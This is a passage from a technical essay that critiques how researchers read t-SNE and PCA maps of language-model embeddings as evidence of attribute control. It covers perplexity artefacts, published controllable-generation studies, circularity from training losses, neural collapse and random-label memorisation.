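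Distances between groups are only slightly more informative. In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) tested the algorithm on small artificial datasets with known shapes. One dataset had three groups of 50 points, with one pair of groups five times as far apart as another. At a perplexity of 50 the map showed this difference, but at lower values the three groups looked equally far apart. With 200 points in each group, none of the perplexities they tried gave a good result. The suitable perplexity depends on the number of points, and with real sentence vectors nobody knows in advance what the map should look like.

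Despite such warnings, *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) found that analysts commonly interpret the distances between clusters on plots that do not preserve them. On such a plot, a wide gap between "joy" and "sadness" and a narrow one between "joy" and "surprise" would not be evidence that the model distinguishes the first pair better.

t-SNE uses a separate width for each point, so the sizes and densities of groups on the map are unreliable. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped two groups, one ten times as spread out as the other, and they appeared about the same size. They also placed a tight group of 75 points inside a group that was 50 times more spread out, in 50 dimensions. At a perplexity of 30, the map correctly showed one group inside the other but greatly enlarged the inner one. At a perplexity of 50, the outer group became a ring,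 which a reader could easily mistake for a one-dimensional structure in the data. So a map with negative sentences in a compact blob and positive ones in a loose cloud doesn't show that the model represents negative sentiment more consistently.

A t-SNE map can even show groups that don't exist in the data. Wattenberg and colleagues drew 500 random points from a single Gaussian cloud in 100 dimensions, so the data had no clusters. At a perplexity of 2, the map showed what looked like dramatic clusters. With so few effective neighbours, each point is tied mainly to the one or two that happen to be nearest, and these chance ties pull the points into clumps. At a perplexity of 30, the points spread out evenly.

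Clumps of this kind would not normally match the labels, since the labels had no influence on them. A map whose clumps each have a single colour is therefore much better evidence than one that merely has clumps. But the perplexity alone may determine the number of clumps or create apparent subgroups within one attribute.

Low perplexity can also make the result less stable. Wattenberg and colleagues mapped points from a three-dimensional knotted loop five times at a perplexity of 2. Two runs gave a circle, and the other three broke the loop in different places. At a perplexity of 50, all five runs looked the same apart from rotation and reflection. Perplexity can also be too high. In a simple dataset with two well-separated clusters, the map showed both at values from 5 to 50, but they merged at 100. Wattenberg and colleagues advise keeping the perplexity below the number of points, because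 software can otherwise behave unexpectedly. Stopping a run too soon also distorts the map, typically by making groups look pinched into lines or dots.

Readers can rarely check for any of this. In *Stop Misusing t-SNE and UMAP for Visual Analytics*, Jeon, Park and colleagues (2026) reviewed 136 papers that used such plots, 75 of them with t-SNE. They report that nearly all the studies they examined left out settings such as the perplexity.

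Near neighbours are the part of the map most likely to be meaningful, because they contribute most to the quantity that t-SNE minimizes. Van der Maaten and Hinton tested this on the handwritten digits by predicting the class of each image from its nearest neighbour. Their map showed 6,000 images, and they made it with a variant of t-SNE that used all 60,000 to compute the probabilities. The error was 5.75% with the 784 original pixel values and 5.13% with the two map coordinates, so the map kept almost all the information about class that the nearest neighbour provided.

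Text is harder to map accurately. De Bodt and colleagues mapped about 486,000 paragraphs from the Simple English Wikipedia, each represented by a vector of 768 numbers, and counted how many of a paragraph's ten nearest neighbours were still among its ten nearest on the map. t-SNE kept 26% of them, which is far more than chance and more than the 8% kept by UMAP, a related method. Some of the lost neighbours probably remained close by, since with so many paragraphs a small shift is enough to push a point out of the top ten. Topics such as video games and mathematics still formed recognisable groups. It seems reasonable to trust that a sentence deep inside a coloured region has mostly similar sentences around it, but not that the dot next to it is its closest match.

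Jeon and colleagues sorted the uses of these plots into seven tasks. They consider t-SNE suited to finding neighbours, outliers and clusters, but not to judging how well separated labelled classes are, which is how researchers use it when they plot sentiment or topic. According to the evidence they collected, t-SNE can show whether classes mix, but it tends to exaggerate the distance between them. Bergam, Snoeck and Verma (2025) prove in *t-SNE Exaggerates Clusters, Provably* that the strength of the clustering in the data cannot always be inferred from the map.

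Jeon and colleagues consider PCA better suited to judging separation. PCA finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the perpendicular direction along which they vary most, and plots the vectors on those two axes. It has no perplexity or random start, the axes have a definite meaning, and two points can never be farther apart on the plot than in the original space. For the four sentences, PCA would put the two pairs 1.87 apart, close to the true distance of 2, and partners at most 1 apart. But two directions may hold very little of the information. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, they accounted for 6.6% of the variance, and the plot kept less than 1% of the ten nearest neighbours. Groups that overlap on a PCA plot can therefore be well apart along a direction that the plot leaves out. This probably explains why positive and negative points overlapped until Gu and colleagues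 plotted sentiment alone.

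## What have published studies plotted and concluded?

Two years before Zhu and colleagues made their maps, Zhang and colleagues used almost the same procedure on a Chinese dialogue model, DASC (Dialogue Attribute Space Controller). DASC writes the next reply in a conversation. The user can set three aspects of the reply, with 13 attributes in total: gender style (male, female or neutral), emotion (eight labels, including "none"), and whether the reply is a question.

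The generator is a Chinese version of BART, a network whose encoder reads the conversation and whose decoder writes the reply. At each token $n$ of the reply, the decoder computes a hidden state $h_n$. DASC multiplies it by a trained matrix to get what Zhang and colleagues call an attribute context embedding:

$$\hat{h}_n^k = W^k h_n$$

Here $k$ is the attribute, and each attribute has its own matrix. Every token in the vocabulary also has a vector in the same space. During generation, DASC raises the probability of tokens whose vectors have a large dot product with the context embedding. If the user asks for a happy reply, the probability of "glad" should rise more than that of "sad".

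Zhang and colleagues made the map from replies in the development set, which has 2,439 utterances held out from training. They fed the replies to the model, averaged the context embeddings over the decoder's tokens, and coloured each point by emotion. They describe the emotions as "clearly separated" and take this as support for DASC's "strong controllability". They interpret two more maps, for gender style and for questions, the same way.

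Software assigned the labels that colour these maps. The dialogue data had no attribute labels, so Zhang and colleagues trained one classifier for gender style and another for emotion, with accuracies of 95% and 94%. If the emotion classifier did equally well on the dialogues, about 150 of the 2,439 utterances would have the wrong emotion label. The same classifiers labelled the training data, so DASC learned to reproduce their labels, including the wrong ones, and the map partly shows how well it does that. The question label depends only on whether the reply contains a question mark, so a network could separate those two groups by detecting that one character.

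Some emotions may also have very few points. Zhang and colleagues describe their test set as extremely skewed, and even the sample of 100 conversations they balanced for human judges had only five each for anger, surprise and fear. If the development set is similar, points for the rare emotions would have most of their neighbours in other groups at a typical perplexity.

### Thirteen matrices and one point per reply

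Each token has 13 context embeddings, one per matrix, but each reply has only one point on the map. Zhang and colleagues don't say which matrix or matrices they used for that point.

This could matter a great deal. Multiplying every token's hidden state by a matrix and then averaging gives the same result as averaging first and multiplying afterwards:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} W^k h_n = W^k\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} h_n\right)$$

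Each point is the plain sentence vector multiplied by a matrix. If all replies were multiplied by the same matrix, the labels had no influence on the points' positions. But if happy replies were multiplied by the happiness matrix and sad replies by the sadness matrix, the labels influenced the positions before t-SNE started.

Suppose every reply has the same plain sentence vector, (1, 1), so the hidden states contain no information about emotion. The happiness matrix triples the first coordinate and sets the second to zero, and the sadness matrix does the reverse. Every happy reply then becomes (3, 0) and every sad one becomes (0, 3). The map would show two perfect groups, produced entirely by the labels.

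This is plausible because DASC, when it generates a reply, uses only the matrices of the requested attributes and averages their outputs. A plotting script that reused this code would send each reply through the matrices for that reply's labels. Zhang and colleagues released their code, and anyone who wants to rely on the map should check this there first.

### Should sentiment and topic lie apart or overlap?

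Zhang and colleagues also plotted DASC's vectors for single words related to the attributes, without averaging, next to the same words' vectors in the original language model. In DASC's space, words from different aspects were easier to separate, and words from the same aspect were closer together even if they were different parts of speech, such as "handsome" and "male". Opposites such as "male" and "female" were still apart.

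This is better evidence than the emotion map because the second map suggests that the arrangement came from DASC's training and wasn't already in the language model. However, Zhang and colleagues chose the words themselves, and they published no such comparison for whole replies, although the plain sentence vectors would have provided one.

They present the separation between aspects as one reason DASC can combine attributes. In *MacLaSa*, Ding, Pang and colleagues (2023) hoped the aspects would overlap instead. Their system is a variational autoencoder. Its encoder, initialized from BERT, compresses a sentence into a vector of 128 numbers, and its decoder, initialized from GPT-2 medium, reconstructs the sentence from that vector. Because the vector represents the whole sentence, they did not need to average hidden states for the plot.

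Ding and colleagues used the same film reviews and news stories as Gu and colleagues, with 20,000 sentences per attribute. Both of their t-SNE maps show positive and negative sentiment, with world news and sports added on the first and business and science/technology on the second. They report that attributes of the same aspect, such as positive and negative, are well separated on both maps, while sentiment and topic overlap on the first and have nearby centres on the second. They credit the separation to one training term and the closeness to another, which they took from Gu and colleagues.

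Both interpretations make sense for their systems. To write a happy question, DASC averages the context embeddings for "happy" and "question". A word's dot product with this average equals the average of its dot products with the two embeddings, so words that suit either attribute become more likely even if the embeddings are far apart. MacLaSa, like Gu and colleagues' method, needs the regions for the two attributes to overlap.

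But this means researchers can present either arrangement as a success. A reader who doesn't know how the system combines attributes can't tell which one is the better result. Ding and colleagues have a stronger case because they included a training term specifically to bring the aspects together, so they had a prediction that the map could have contradicted.

Ding and colleagues also note that negative reviews are closer to world news than to sports on the first map, which they explain by the amount of world news about war, disease and famine. The generated text fits this, with both attributes correct in 54% of outputs for negative world news and 31% for negative sports. These percentages are much better evidence than a gap on a t-SNE map. But the content of the news can't be the whole explanation, because two of the five methods they compared with MacLaSa did slightly worse on negative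 world news than on negative sports.

The two maps show only two of the six possible topic pairs. One, business and science/technology, is probably among the hardest to separate, since a lot of technology news is about companies. World news and business never appear on the same map, although a story about a trade dispute could belong to either.

### Whose vectors do the 2025 maps show?

Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned much larger language models, including Qwen2-7B-Instruct, with LoRA, which leaves the original network unchanged and trains small sets of additional weights. Their framework has eight such sets, and a gating function determines how much each one contributes, depending on whether the task is sentiment, topic, length or some other aspect.

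The paper reports making its t-SNE plots by feeding "responses from the attribute set into the classifier" and averaging the tokens' "attribute context embeddings". It presents the separation as demonstrating both attribute awareness and superior control over multiple attributes.

It isn't clear which network Zhu and colleagues mean by "the classifier". Their framework consists of a language model, the LoRA weights and the gating function, and they define no classifier within it. "Attribute context embedding" is DASC's term for the output of a trained matrix, but they describe no such matrix. The only classifiers they name are outside ones that score the generated text. They use three RoBERTa networks (a later version of BERT), two for sentiment and one for topic, and Google's Perspective service for toxicity.

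The framework may have a classifier layer like DASC's that the description leaves out. If so, the maps would show vectors computed from the generator's hidden states. Separation would then be evidence that a trained layer can extract the attributes from those states, though the same question about which matrix each response went through would still apply.

If the classifier is one of the RoBERTa networks, the vectors come from a network that other people trained to recognise emotions or topics. If the framework wrote the plotted responses and the colours show the requested attributes, separation means that RoBERTa can recognise those attributes in the responses, which the accuracy scores already measure more precisely. But Zhu and colleagues used GPT-4 to write their training data. If the plotted responses came from that data, the maps would show nothing about the framework, because it would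 have produced neither the text nor the vectors.

"The classifier" might also be a loose name for the fine-tuned language model, and "attribute context embeddings" might mean its ordinary hidden states. This would be the most interesting case, because the generator itself would separate the attributes. It would still be unclear whether Qwen2 separated them before fine-tuning, and whether the averaged embeddings included those of an instruction that named the attribute.

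The wording gives some support to each reading. Zhu and colleagues write of tokens "in the classifier", which suits RoBERTa, but a single classifier doesn't fit well with separate networks for sentiment and topic. Their conclusion is about the framework, which suits the other two readings. Their description also follows DASC's almost step by step, with "classifier" in place of "model", so they may have had a DASC-like layer in mind. The captions of the t-SNE plots don't help because they don't name the language model, although the captions of the LoRA weight charts do.

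The paper leaves the question open. Zhu and colleagues say they will release their training data, evaluation scripts and fine-tuned models. A classifier layer among the released weights would support the first reading, but only the plotting code or a clarification from the authors could settle the question. Until then, even clean-looking groups in the maps are weak evidence that the generator is attribute-aware.

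### What the three studies reported

| | DASC, emotion map | MacLaSa | Zhu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text shown | Replies from the development set | Film reviews and news, split not stated | "Responses from the attribute set" |
| Source of labels | A trained classifier | The original datasets | Not stated |
| Vector | Average of projected decoder states | One 128-number vector per sentence | Average of "attribute context embeddings" |
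| Network or layer | Matrix applied to the decoder, which one not stated | Encoder output | Not stated |
| Random seed | Fixed for the experiments, value not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Perplexity | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Number of points | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Comparison map | None for replies, one for words | None | None |
| Score for separation | None | None | None |

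The missing settings make the maps hard to reproduce, but the bigger problem is that Zhu and colleagues infer superior performance from maps of a single system. They had already fine-tuned the same language models with ordinary LoRA and by updating all the weights, so they could have mapped these versions without further training. If these versions separated sentiment and topic equally well, the maps would be no reason to prefer the new framework.

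Ding and colleagues credit two loss terms for the arrangement in their map. They trained versions of MacLaSa without one or the other, but published no maps of these versions. A map of the version without the term that pulls the aspects together would have shown whether the overlap depends on that term.

### Recent maps with a baseline or a number

Researchers still publish t-SNE plots as evidence. *Controllable Affective Generation via Latent Vector Steering* (2026) plots the first and last layers of a language model and treats the separation as strong empirical evidence. The paper also adds emotion vectors to the model's hidden states and finds that the text becomes more emotional, so its case doesn't rest on the plot.

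*Semantic Flow Regularization* (2026) tests a training method meant to make a model's responses more varied, and it includes a comparison that the three earlier studies lack. One map shows hidden states from a model trained this way for ten questions, each answered in nine personas, and a second map shows the same for a model with ordinary fine-tuning. The personas separate more clearly under the new method than under ordinary fine-tuning, where they mix. Since the persona is part of the prompt, some separation would be unsurprising in any model, and the second map gives an idea of how much to expect.

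The same work also reports a score computed from the hidden states. The score is the variation between questions within one persona divided by the variation between personas on one question, so lower values mean clearer separation. At the first position in the response, ordinary fine-tuning scored 0.97 and the new method scored 0.96. At the second position, they scored 0.68 and 0.54. The improvement at the second position is moderate, since even under the new method the variation within a persona is more than half as large as the variation between personas. The difference between the two positions also suggests that the choice of token can determine whether a method appears to work.

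Shuffling the labels provides a baseline without a second model. Wen and Tan (2026), in *Beyond Generative Decoding*, adapted a multimodal language model to rate the sentiment of video clips from −3 to +3. Besides a t-SNE map, they report the difference between nearest neighbours' labels, which was 0.950 with the real labels and 1.896 with shuffled ones. Neighbours' labels therefore differed about half as much as they would by chance, but still by almost a full point on a seven-point scale, which would be hard to judge from coloured dots.

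*iBERT* (2025) presents a model that builds its text vectors from components called senses, and compares maps of the vectors before and after removing the sense most closely linked to a writing style. After the removal, texts with the style moved closer to those without it, reducing the relative distance by up to 84%. Removing unrelated senses left the two groups well apart, so the shift wasn't just the result of disturbing the vectors. The paper cautions readers to interpret the maps qualitatively.

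Stating the t-SNE settings also helps, partly because readers can then question them. *Evaluating Generalization and Representation Stability in Small LMs* (2025) plots averaged final-layer hidden states from three models of the GPT-2 family, using a perplexity of 3. The groups overlap in the smallest model and are well separated in the largest, and the accuracy of a linear classifier follows the same trend. However, such a low perplexity can produce clumps even in random data. The colours also mark three different tasks (sentiment classification, arithmetic and question answering). A network could distinguish these by surface features such as digits and question marks, so good separation in this plot is little evidence that the model distinguishes positive from negative sentiment.

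A score can also show that a model groups texts by something other than the attribute. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) compares texts that express an emotion through obvious keywords with texts that express it only through the situation. It uses PCA maps and the silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when points lie closer to their own group than to the nearest other group. For the base version of Llama 3 8B, the score was 0.044 for grouping by emotion and 0.117 for grouping by kind of text. The model's vectors depended more on whether a text contained keywords than on which emotion it expressed. In the version trained to follow instructions, the score for emotion rose to 0.091 and was higher than the score for kind of text. All of these scores are close to zero, so neither grouping came close to forming distinct clusters in either version.

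## Would a trained classifier's embeddings separate anyway?

A network that learns to classify sentences by sentiment has to give positive and negative sentences different vectors, because its answer depends on nothing else. If a researcher plots those vectors and finds two groups, the plot may only confirm that the training worked. This circularity objection has three steps:

1. Training rewards the network for vectors that separate the labels.
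2. The map shows vectors from the same network, coloured by the same labels.
3. Separated colours are therefore what anyone should expect after successful training, and the classifier's accuracy already measures how successful it was.

If a classifier with a linear last layer labels 95% of sentences correctly, flat boundaries divide 95% of their embeddings correctly. We know this from the accuracy alone, without a t-SNE plot. A plot could add information about the size of the gaps between groups, but t-SNE is unreliable for judging those gaps.

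### What the training losses reward

The framework of Zhu and colleagues is the clearest case, because two of its loss terms come close to describing the picture. The attribute exclusion loss is a penalty for any two attributes of the same aspect whose centres are less than 1 apart:

$$\mathcal{L}_e = \sum_{\mu<\nu} \max\left(1 - \lVert C_\mu - C_\nu\rVert,\ 0\right)$$

$C_\mu$ is the average of the hidden states for attribute $\mu$ at the output of the last block. If the centres for joy and sadness are 0.4 apart, the penalty is 0.6, and from a distance of 1 upwards it is zero. The attribute gap loss adds up the distances from the individual hidden states $H_\mu^j$ to their own centre:

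$$\mathcal{L}_g = \sum_\mu \sum_j \lVert H_\mu^j - C_\mu\rVert$$

The third term, the aspect-adaptive loss, is Gu and colleagues' penalty on the distance between the centres of whole aspects, $M_s$ and $M_t$:

$$\mathcal{L}_{ada} = \sum_{s<t} \lVert M_s - M_t\rVert$$

In the total loss, next-token prediction has a weight of 0.7, the aspect-adaptive loss 0.2, and the two attribute losses together 0.1.

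Zhu and colleagues want the attribute losses to make different attributes "as independent as possible" and each attribute "as cohesive as possible", and they use the same two phrases to describe the resulting t-SNE maps.

The formulas also appear to average over training instructions, each of which names its attribute. If so, the network could lower the attribute losses by detecting the word "joy" in the instruction, without representing anything about joyful text.

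This training is likely to separate the embeddings, but low losses don't guarantee a clean map. Suppose two centres are 5 apart and the points lie 4 from their own centre on average. Dividing every vector by 5 leaves the centres 1 apart, so the exclusion loss is still zero, while the gap loss falls by 80%. The t-SNE map would not change, because the algorithm adapts its kernel widths to the scale of the data. Next-token prediction wouldn't necessarily get worse either, since models like Qwen2 rescale the last block's output before predicting a token.

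When Zhu and colleagues trained versions without either attribute loss, the average score over six tasks fell from 82.78 to 82.11 for Qwen2-7B-Instruct and from 79.12 to 77.55 for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. The average also covers text length and required keywords, so the effect on sentiment and topic alone could be larger or smaller. If these losses produced the clean groups in the t-SNE maps, then on Qwen2 those groups came with an average gain of less than one point.

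Ding and colleagues reward separation in MacLaSa through an ordinary classification loss. Each aspect has its own classification layer, which predicts the attribute from the sentence's vector $z_i$:

$$\mathcal{L}_C = -\sum_i \log p(a_i \mid z_i)$$

A positive review contributes 0.11 to the loss if the layer gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, and 2.30 if it gives 0.1. This term falls as the encoder moves positive reviews to the correct side of a boundary, and keeps falling, by less and less, as they move farther from it. Nothing in the term pulls them towards a common centre. The aspect discrepancy loss has the same form as the aspect-adaptive loss above, and all of MacLaSa's loss terms have a weight of 1.

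Removing the classification loss lowered the share of outputs with both attributes correct from 59.2% to 47.5%, and removing the discrepancy loss lowered it to 51.2%. Even without the classification loss, the share was nearly four times the 12.5% expected from guessing, although Ding and colleagues write that the vector space collapses completely in that case. The results varied a lot between runs, with a standard deviation of 12.7 points, so some runs may have failed while others did well. After training the encoder, MacLaSa trains the classifiers that steer generation on frozen vectors. These classifiers evidently found usable information about the attributes even when the encoder had not been trained with a loss to separate them.

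In DASC, Zhang and colleagues apply the loss to the same vectors that they later average and plot. At each token $n$, a sentence-level loss trains the attribute context embedding $\hat{h}_n$ to predict whether the complete reply has attribute $a$. The predicted probability is $\sigma(v_a \cdot \hat{h}_n)$, where $v_a$ is a learned vector and $\sigma$ turns any score into a number between 0 and 1. Since the score is linear, the averaged vector's score is the average of the token scores. If the four tokens of a happy reply score 1, 2, 3 and 2 for happiness, the reply's averaged vector scores 2, which corresponds to a probability of 0.88. Once the loss is low, a flat boundary must therefore separate the averaged vectors of almost all happy replies from those of almost all others. A second, token-level loss trains the same embeddings to have a large dot product with words that suit the attribute.

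### What fine-tuning does to text vectors

Fine-tuning groups text vectors by label, and it can change the grouping far more than the accuracy. Zhou and Srikumar (2021), in *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, counted how many non-overlapping, single-label clusters it takes to cover a dataset. On a set of sentences with 50 labels, BERT-base needed 162 clusters before fine-tuning and 51 after. The accuracy of a small classifier trained on the frozen vectors rose only from 85.2% to 90.4%.

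A map of BERT-base might look scattered before fine-tuning and tidy afterwards, even though most of the information about the labels was there from the start. In the smallest BERT model, which has two layers, fine-tuning by contrast reduced the number of clusters from 399 to 51 and also raised accuracy from 68.1% to 84.0%. On tasks where the labels were already separable, fine-tuning pushed the groups farther apart.

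### Neural collapse

In its extreme form, this grouping is called neural collapse. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image classifier on seven datasets and kept going after the networks classified almost every training image correctly. In this late phase, they observed four changes in the last-layer vectors and the classifier that uses them:

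- The vectors of each class shrink towards the class mean.
- The class means become equally long, measured from the overall mean, and equally far apart in angle.
- The classifier's weights for each class line up with that class's mean.
- The classifier's decision becomes equivalent to choosing the nearest class mean.

With $C$ classes, the cosine of the angle between any two class means approaches $-1/(C-1)$. The means of two sentiment classes would point in opposite directions. Any two of four topic means would be about 109° apart (a cosine of −1/3), like the corners of a regular tetrahedron seen from its centre.

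If a sentence classifier collapsed completely, all its training sentences about sport would have the same vector. A plot of the training sentences would show one tight clump per label and no information beyond the label. The vectors for different labels would also be equally far apart, so "joy" would be no closer to "surprise" than to "sadness".

How close real networks come to this depends on the task. *Reducing Class-Wise Performance Disparity via Margin Regularization* (2026) notes that in the original experiments, the ratio of within-class to between-class variance was about 0.0001 for handwritten digits but above 1 for ImageNet, a much harder collection of photographs.

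The length of training matters too. Papyan and colleagues made 350 passes through most of their datasets. Ding and colleagues made 50, and Zhu and colleagues made nine for their smaller models and three for the largest. However, the gap loss of Zhu and colleagues directly rewards a network for pulling each attribute's embeddings towards their centre, while the image classifiers showed neural collapse without any such loss term.

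Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025), in *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, looked for neural collapse in BERT-Base after fine-tuning it to detect toxic comments and, separately, to judge whether one sentence contradicts or follows from another. Their measure, the variation within classes relative to the variation between them, approaches zero under collapse. It fell during the first few passes through the training data and then stayed roughly level, even after more than three times the usual number of training steps. They saw no strong evidence of collapse in BERT or in the image network they tested.

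This result may not carry over to averaged sentence vectors. The BERT features that Hill and colleagues measured have 98,304 dimensions on one dataset and 168,960 on the other. BERT-Base has 768 dimensions per token, so these are exactly the sizes of 128 and 220 token vectors placed end to end. Two toxic comments with different words in each position could be far apart in such a space even if their averaged token vectors were nearly the same.

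There is also reason to expect less collapse in generators. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) measured 14 language models from the GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen2.5 families and found that in nearly all of them, 79% to 91% of the variance was between occurrences of the same token in different contexts. Next-word prediction requires this variation because the right word depends on the context. The classes in that paper are tokens and categories of tokens rather than sentiments or topics, but the same requirement should apply to Zhu and colleagues' framework, where next-token prediction has most of the weight. A generator's hidden states are therefore less certain to separate than those of a network that only classifies.

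### Networks can group examples by meaningless labels

Random labels show how far training can separate embeddings when there is no real attribute to learn. The labels are unrelated to the content of the training examples, so a classifier can fit them only by memorising the examples.

Anagnostidis, Bachmann and colleagues (2022), in *The Curious Case of Benign Memorization*, trained image classifiers this way on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The networks learned to give every training image its random label. To find out what this did to the vectors, Anagnostidis and colleagues predicted the true class of new images from their 20 nearest neighbours among the training images. Guessing would be right 10% of the time. These are the results for the vectors that one of the networks, a ResNet18, passed to its last few layers:

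| Training | True class predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 40.6% |
| Random labels | 12.4% |
| Random labels, altered images | 76.2% |
| True labels | 83.6% |
| True labels, altered images | 91.3% |

Training on random labels made the network's nearest neighbours less informative about true classes than they had been before training, and the loss increased with depth. Accuracy in predicting the true class from nearest neighbours fell from 36.9% to 34.3% in the first layer tested and from 24.2% to 10.5% in the last, where nearly all the information was lost.

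The training images were cropped, flipped, recoloured and blended afresh during training. This produced too many versions for the network to memorise individually, so it had to learn what the versions of an image have in common. Most of its layers then grouped images by their real content, and only the last layers fitted the random labels. In those last layers, a training image's nearest neighbours mostly shared its random label but matched its true class no more often than chance. A t-SNE map of those layers, coloured by random label, would probably show separate groups for the ten meaningless labels.

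A network trained only on true labels can also retain enough detail to fit random ones. In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier on the true labels of 1.28 million ImageNet photographs. They also gave each photograph one of 100,000 random labels, about 13 photographs per label, and trained a single linear layer to predict the random labels from the network's last vectors. The random labels influenced only this extra layer.

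By the end of training, the extra layer predicted about 70% of the random labels correctly, compared with 0.001% for guessing. It failed when Becker and colleagues attached it to an untrained network, which suggests that it could not memorise the photographs on its own, despite its many outputs.

This result shows that it means little when a linear layer can predict a label on the examples the network was trained on. It doesn't show that examples with the same label lie close together. There was no reason for photographs with the same random label to do so, and a t-SNE map coloured by those labels would probably show the colours mixed together.

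Both studies mainly concern images, so the numbers may not transfer to sentences. Becker and colleagues ran one experiment on text, using a RoBERTa model trained to classify questions and answers from Yahoo. An extra layer could predict random labels there too, but it predicted them best at layer 7 of 12 and less well in later layers.

### Held-out sentences, earlier layers and untuned models

The natural reply to the circularity objection is to plot sentences the network didn't see in training. A network can memorise the random label of a training sentence, but this doesn't help it predict the random label of a new one. Anagnostidis and colleagues found that the networks that fitted random labels perfectly on unaltered images did no better than chance on new images. If held-out sentences separate by sentiment, the network must have learned something they share with the training sentences,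 whether sentiment itself or something that correlates with it.

In text models, a plot of training sentences can give a false impression of how the label groups are arranged for new sentences. Zhou and Srikumar measured the distances between label groups in the training data and in the test data, then checked how well the two sets of distances correlated. For a small BERT model labelling parts of speech, the correlation was 0.96 before fine-tuning and 0.72 after. For a task on the functions of prepositions, it fell from 0.82 to 0.44, and accuracy also fell slightly.

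The problem should be smaller for large classes. *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence* (2025) proves a bound on the gap between within-class variance in the training data and in the whole population. The bound is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of examples per class, so it is ten times smaller with 10,000 examples than with 100. MacLaSa had 20,000 training sentences per attribute, so its training and held-out plots may look similar, but this is less likely for the rare emotions in DASC's data.

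Testing on held-out sentences rules out memorisation but doesn't fully address the objection. The network was still trained to separate the labels, and separation on new sentences shows that this training generalised. Accuracy on those sentences would show this more precisely.

Plotting an earlier layer helps if the labels had less influence there. The random-label experiments on images support this, since most of the damage was in late layers. But training on labels usually changes the whole network to some extent, and the RoBERTa result suggests that a middle layer can contain more memorised detail than the last one, so held-out sentences are still needed when plotting an earlier layer.

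The cleanest option is a model that never trained on the labels. If the original Qwen2 separates joyful and gloomy sentences, an attribute loss can't have caused the separation, and the map would be evidence about what the model learned from ordinary text. To credit a new framework with the separation, researchers would also need a map of the same held-out sentences after training. They could also train a copy of the framework on shuffled labels, as control tasks do for linear probes. If its training sentences formed equally clean groups, the losses alone could explain the original plot.

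Of the three studies, only Zhang and colleagues' clearly meets one of these conditions. Their maps show held-out replies, so memorisation can't explain the groups. But the vectors still come from the layer the attribute losses act on.

Ding and colleagues don't say which sentences they plotted. Their vectors are the output of an encoder trained on the labels, and the classification and discrepancy losses apply directly to that output.

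Zhu and colleagues also don't say whether the plotted responses were held out. If the vectors came from their fine-tuned model, training would have affected the earlier layers too, because they added trainable weights to all of the model's linear layers. If the vectors came from an outside RoBERTa classifier, the responses were probably new to it, but it had still been trained on emotion or topic labels.

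## Can the map show more or less separation than the vectors have?

Two groups of mathematicians have proved that t-SNE separates clusters on the map if the clusters in the original data are round enough and far enough apart. In *An Analysis of the t-SNE Algorithm for Data Visualization*, Arora, Hu and Kothari give two main conditions for a dataset of $n$ points. Each cluster has a typical squared distance $b$, and a single number $\gamma$ controls how strict the conditions are:

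- Round: no two points in a cluster have a squared distance below $b/(1+\gamma)$, and every point has at least 51% of its cluster within a squared distance of $b$.
- Well separated: two points from different clusters have a squared distance of at least $1+\gamma\log n$ times the larger of the two clusters' $b$.

Each cluster must be at least a tenth of the average cluster size. Under these conditions, t-SNE with early exaggeration will very probably place any two points in the same cluster at most half as far apart as either is from any point outside the cluster.

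With 2,000 sentences and $\gamma = 0.1$, sentences of opposite sentiment would have to be at least $1.33\sqrt{b}$ apart, which is a modest gap. But no two sentences of the same sentiment could be closer than $0.95\sqrt{b}$, and a single pair such as "Great film" and "A great film" could break this condition. A larger $\gamma$ allows more variation within a cluster but requires a bigger gap between clusters. At $\gamma = 1$, the minimum distance is $0.71\sqrt{b}$ for sentences of the same sentiment and $2.9\sqrt{b}$ for sentences of opposite sentiment.

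The theorem in *Clustering with t-SNE, provably*, by Linderman and Steinerberger, requires every pair of points in a cluster to have a neighbour probability of at least about $1/(10nm)$, where $n$ is the total number of points and $m$ is the number in the cluster. This is a tenth of what each pair would have if every point split its total probability, about $1/n$, evenly within the cluster. The cluster then shrinks exponentially during early exaggeration, until its size depends mainly on how much probability its members give to other clusters. Two clusters could shrink to the same place, but with a random start this is extremely unlikely.

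Real data rarely meet these conditions. Yang, Chen and Corander (2021), in *t-SNE Is Not Optimized to Reveal Clusters in Data*, tested nine datasets, two of them artificial, and none met the conditions. One was the set of 10,000 handwritten digits that Linderman and Steinerberger had used as an example. At a perplexity of 30, 46% of the pairs within a class had too little probability, because each image shares its class with far more images than it has effective neighbours. Arora and colleagues' separation condition failed for more than half of the pairs in every dataset, even with $\gamma$ close to zero.

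The maps may still be accurate, since t-SNE can work well without a guarantee, as it did on van der Maaten and Hinton's handwritten digits. The more serious limitation is that both theorems assume clusters in the data and predict the map, while a reader of a published map has to infer from the map whether the vectors are clustered.

### The same map from strong and weak separation

The exact formula for the silhouette score makes it possible to compare the vectors with their map. For a point $i$, let $a(i)$ be its average distance to the other members of its own group, and $b(i)$ its average distance to the members of the nearest other group. The point's score is

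$$S(i) = \frac{b(i) - a(i)}{\max\{a(i), b(i)\}}$$

and the score of a dataset is the average over all its points. A score of 0 means that points are no closer to their own group than to another.

For the four sentences in the t-SNE example, the distance was 1 within a sentiment and 2 between sentiments, so the silhouette is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.50. On a map where the points form a rectangle with sides of 0.5 and 4.9, the silhouette is about 0.90. On the map that collapses each same-sentiment pair into a single point, which fit perfectly, the silhouette is exactly 1.

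The discrepancy can be much larger. Bergam and colleagues use the fact that adding the same constant $C$ to every squared distance has no effect on the map. Each numerator in the neighbour probabilities becomes

$$\exp\left(-\frac{d^2 + C}{2\sigma^2}\right) = \exp\left(-\frac{d^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)\exp\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

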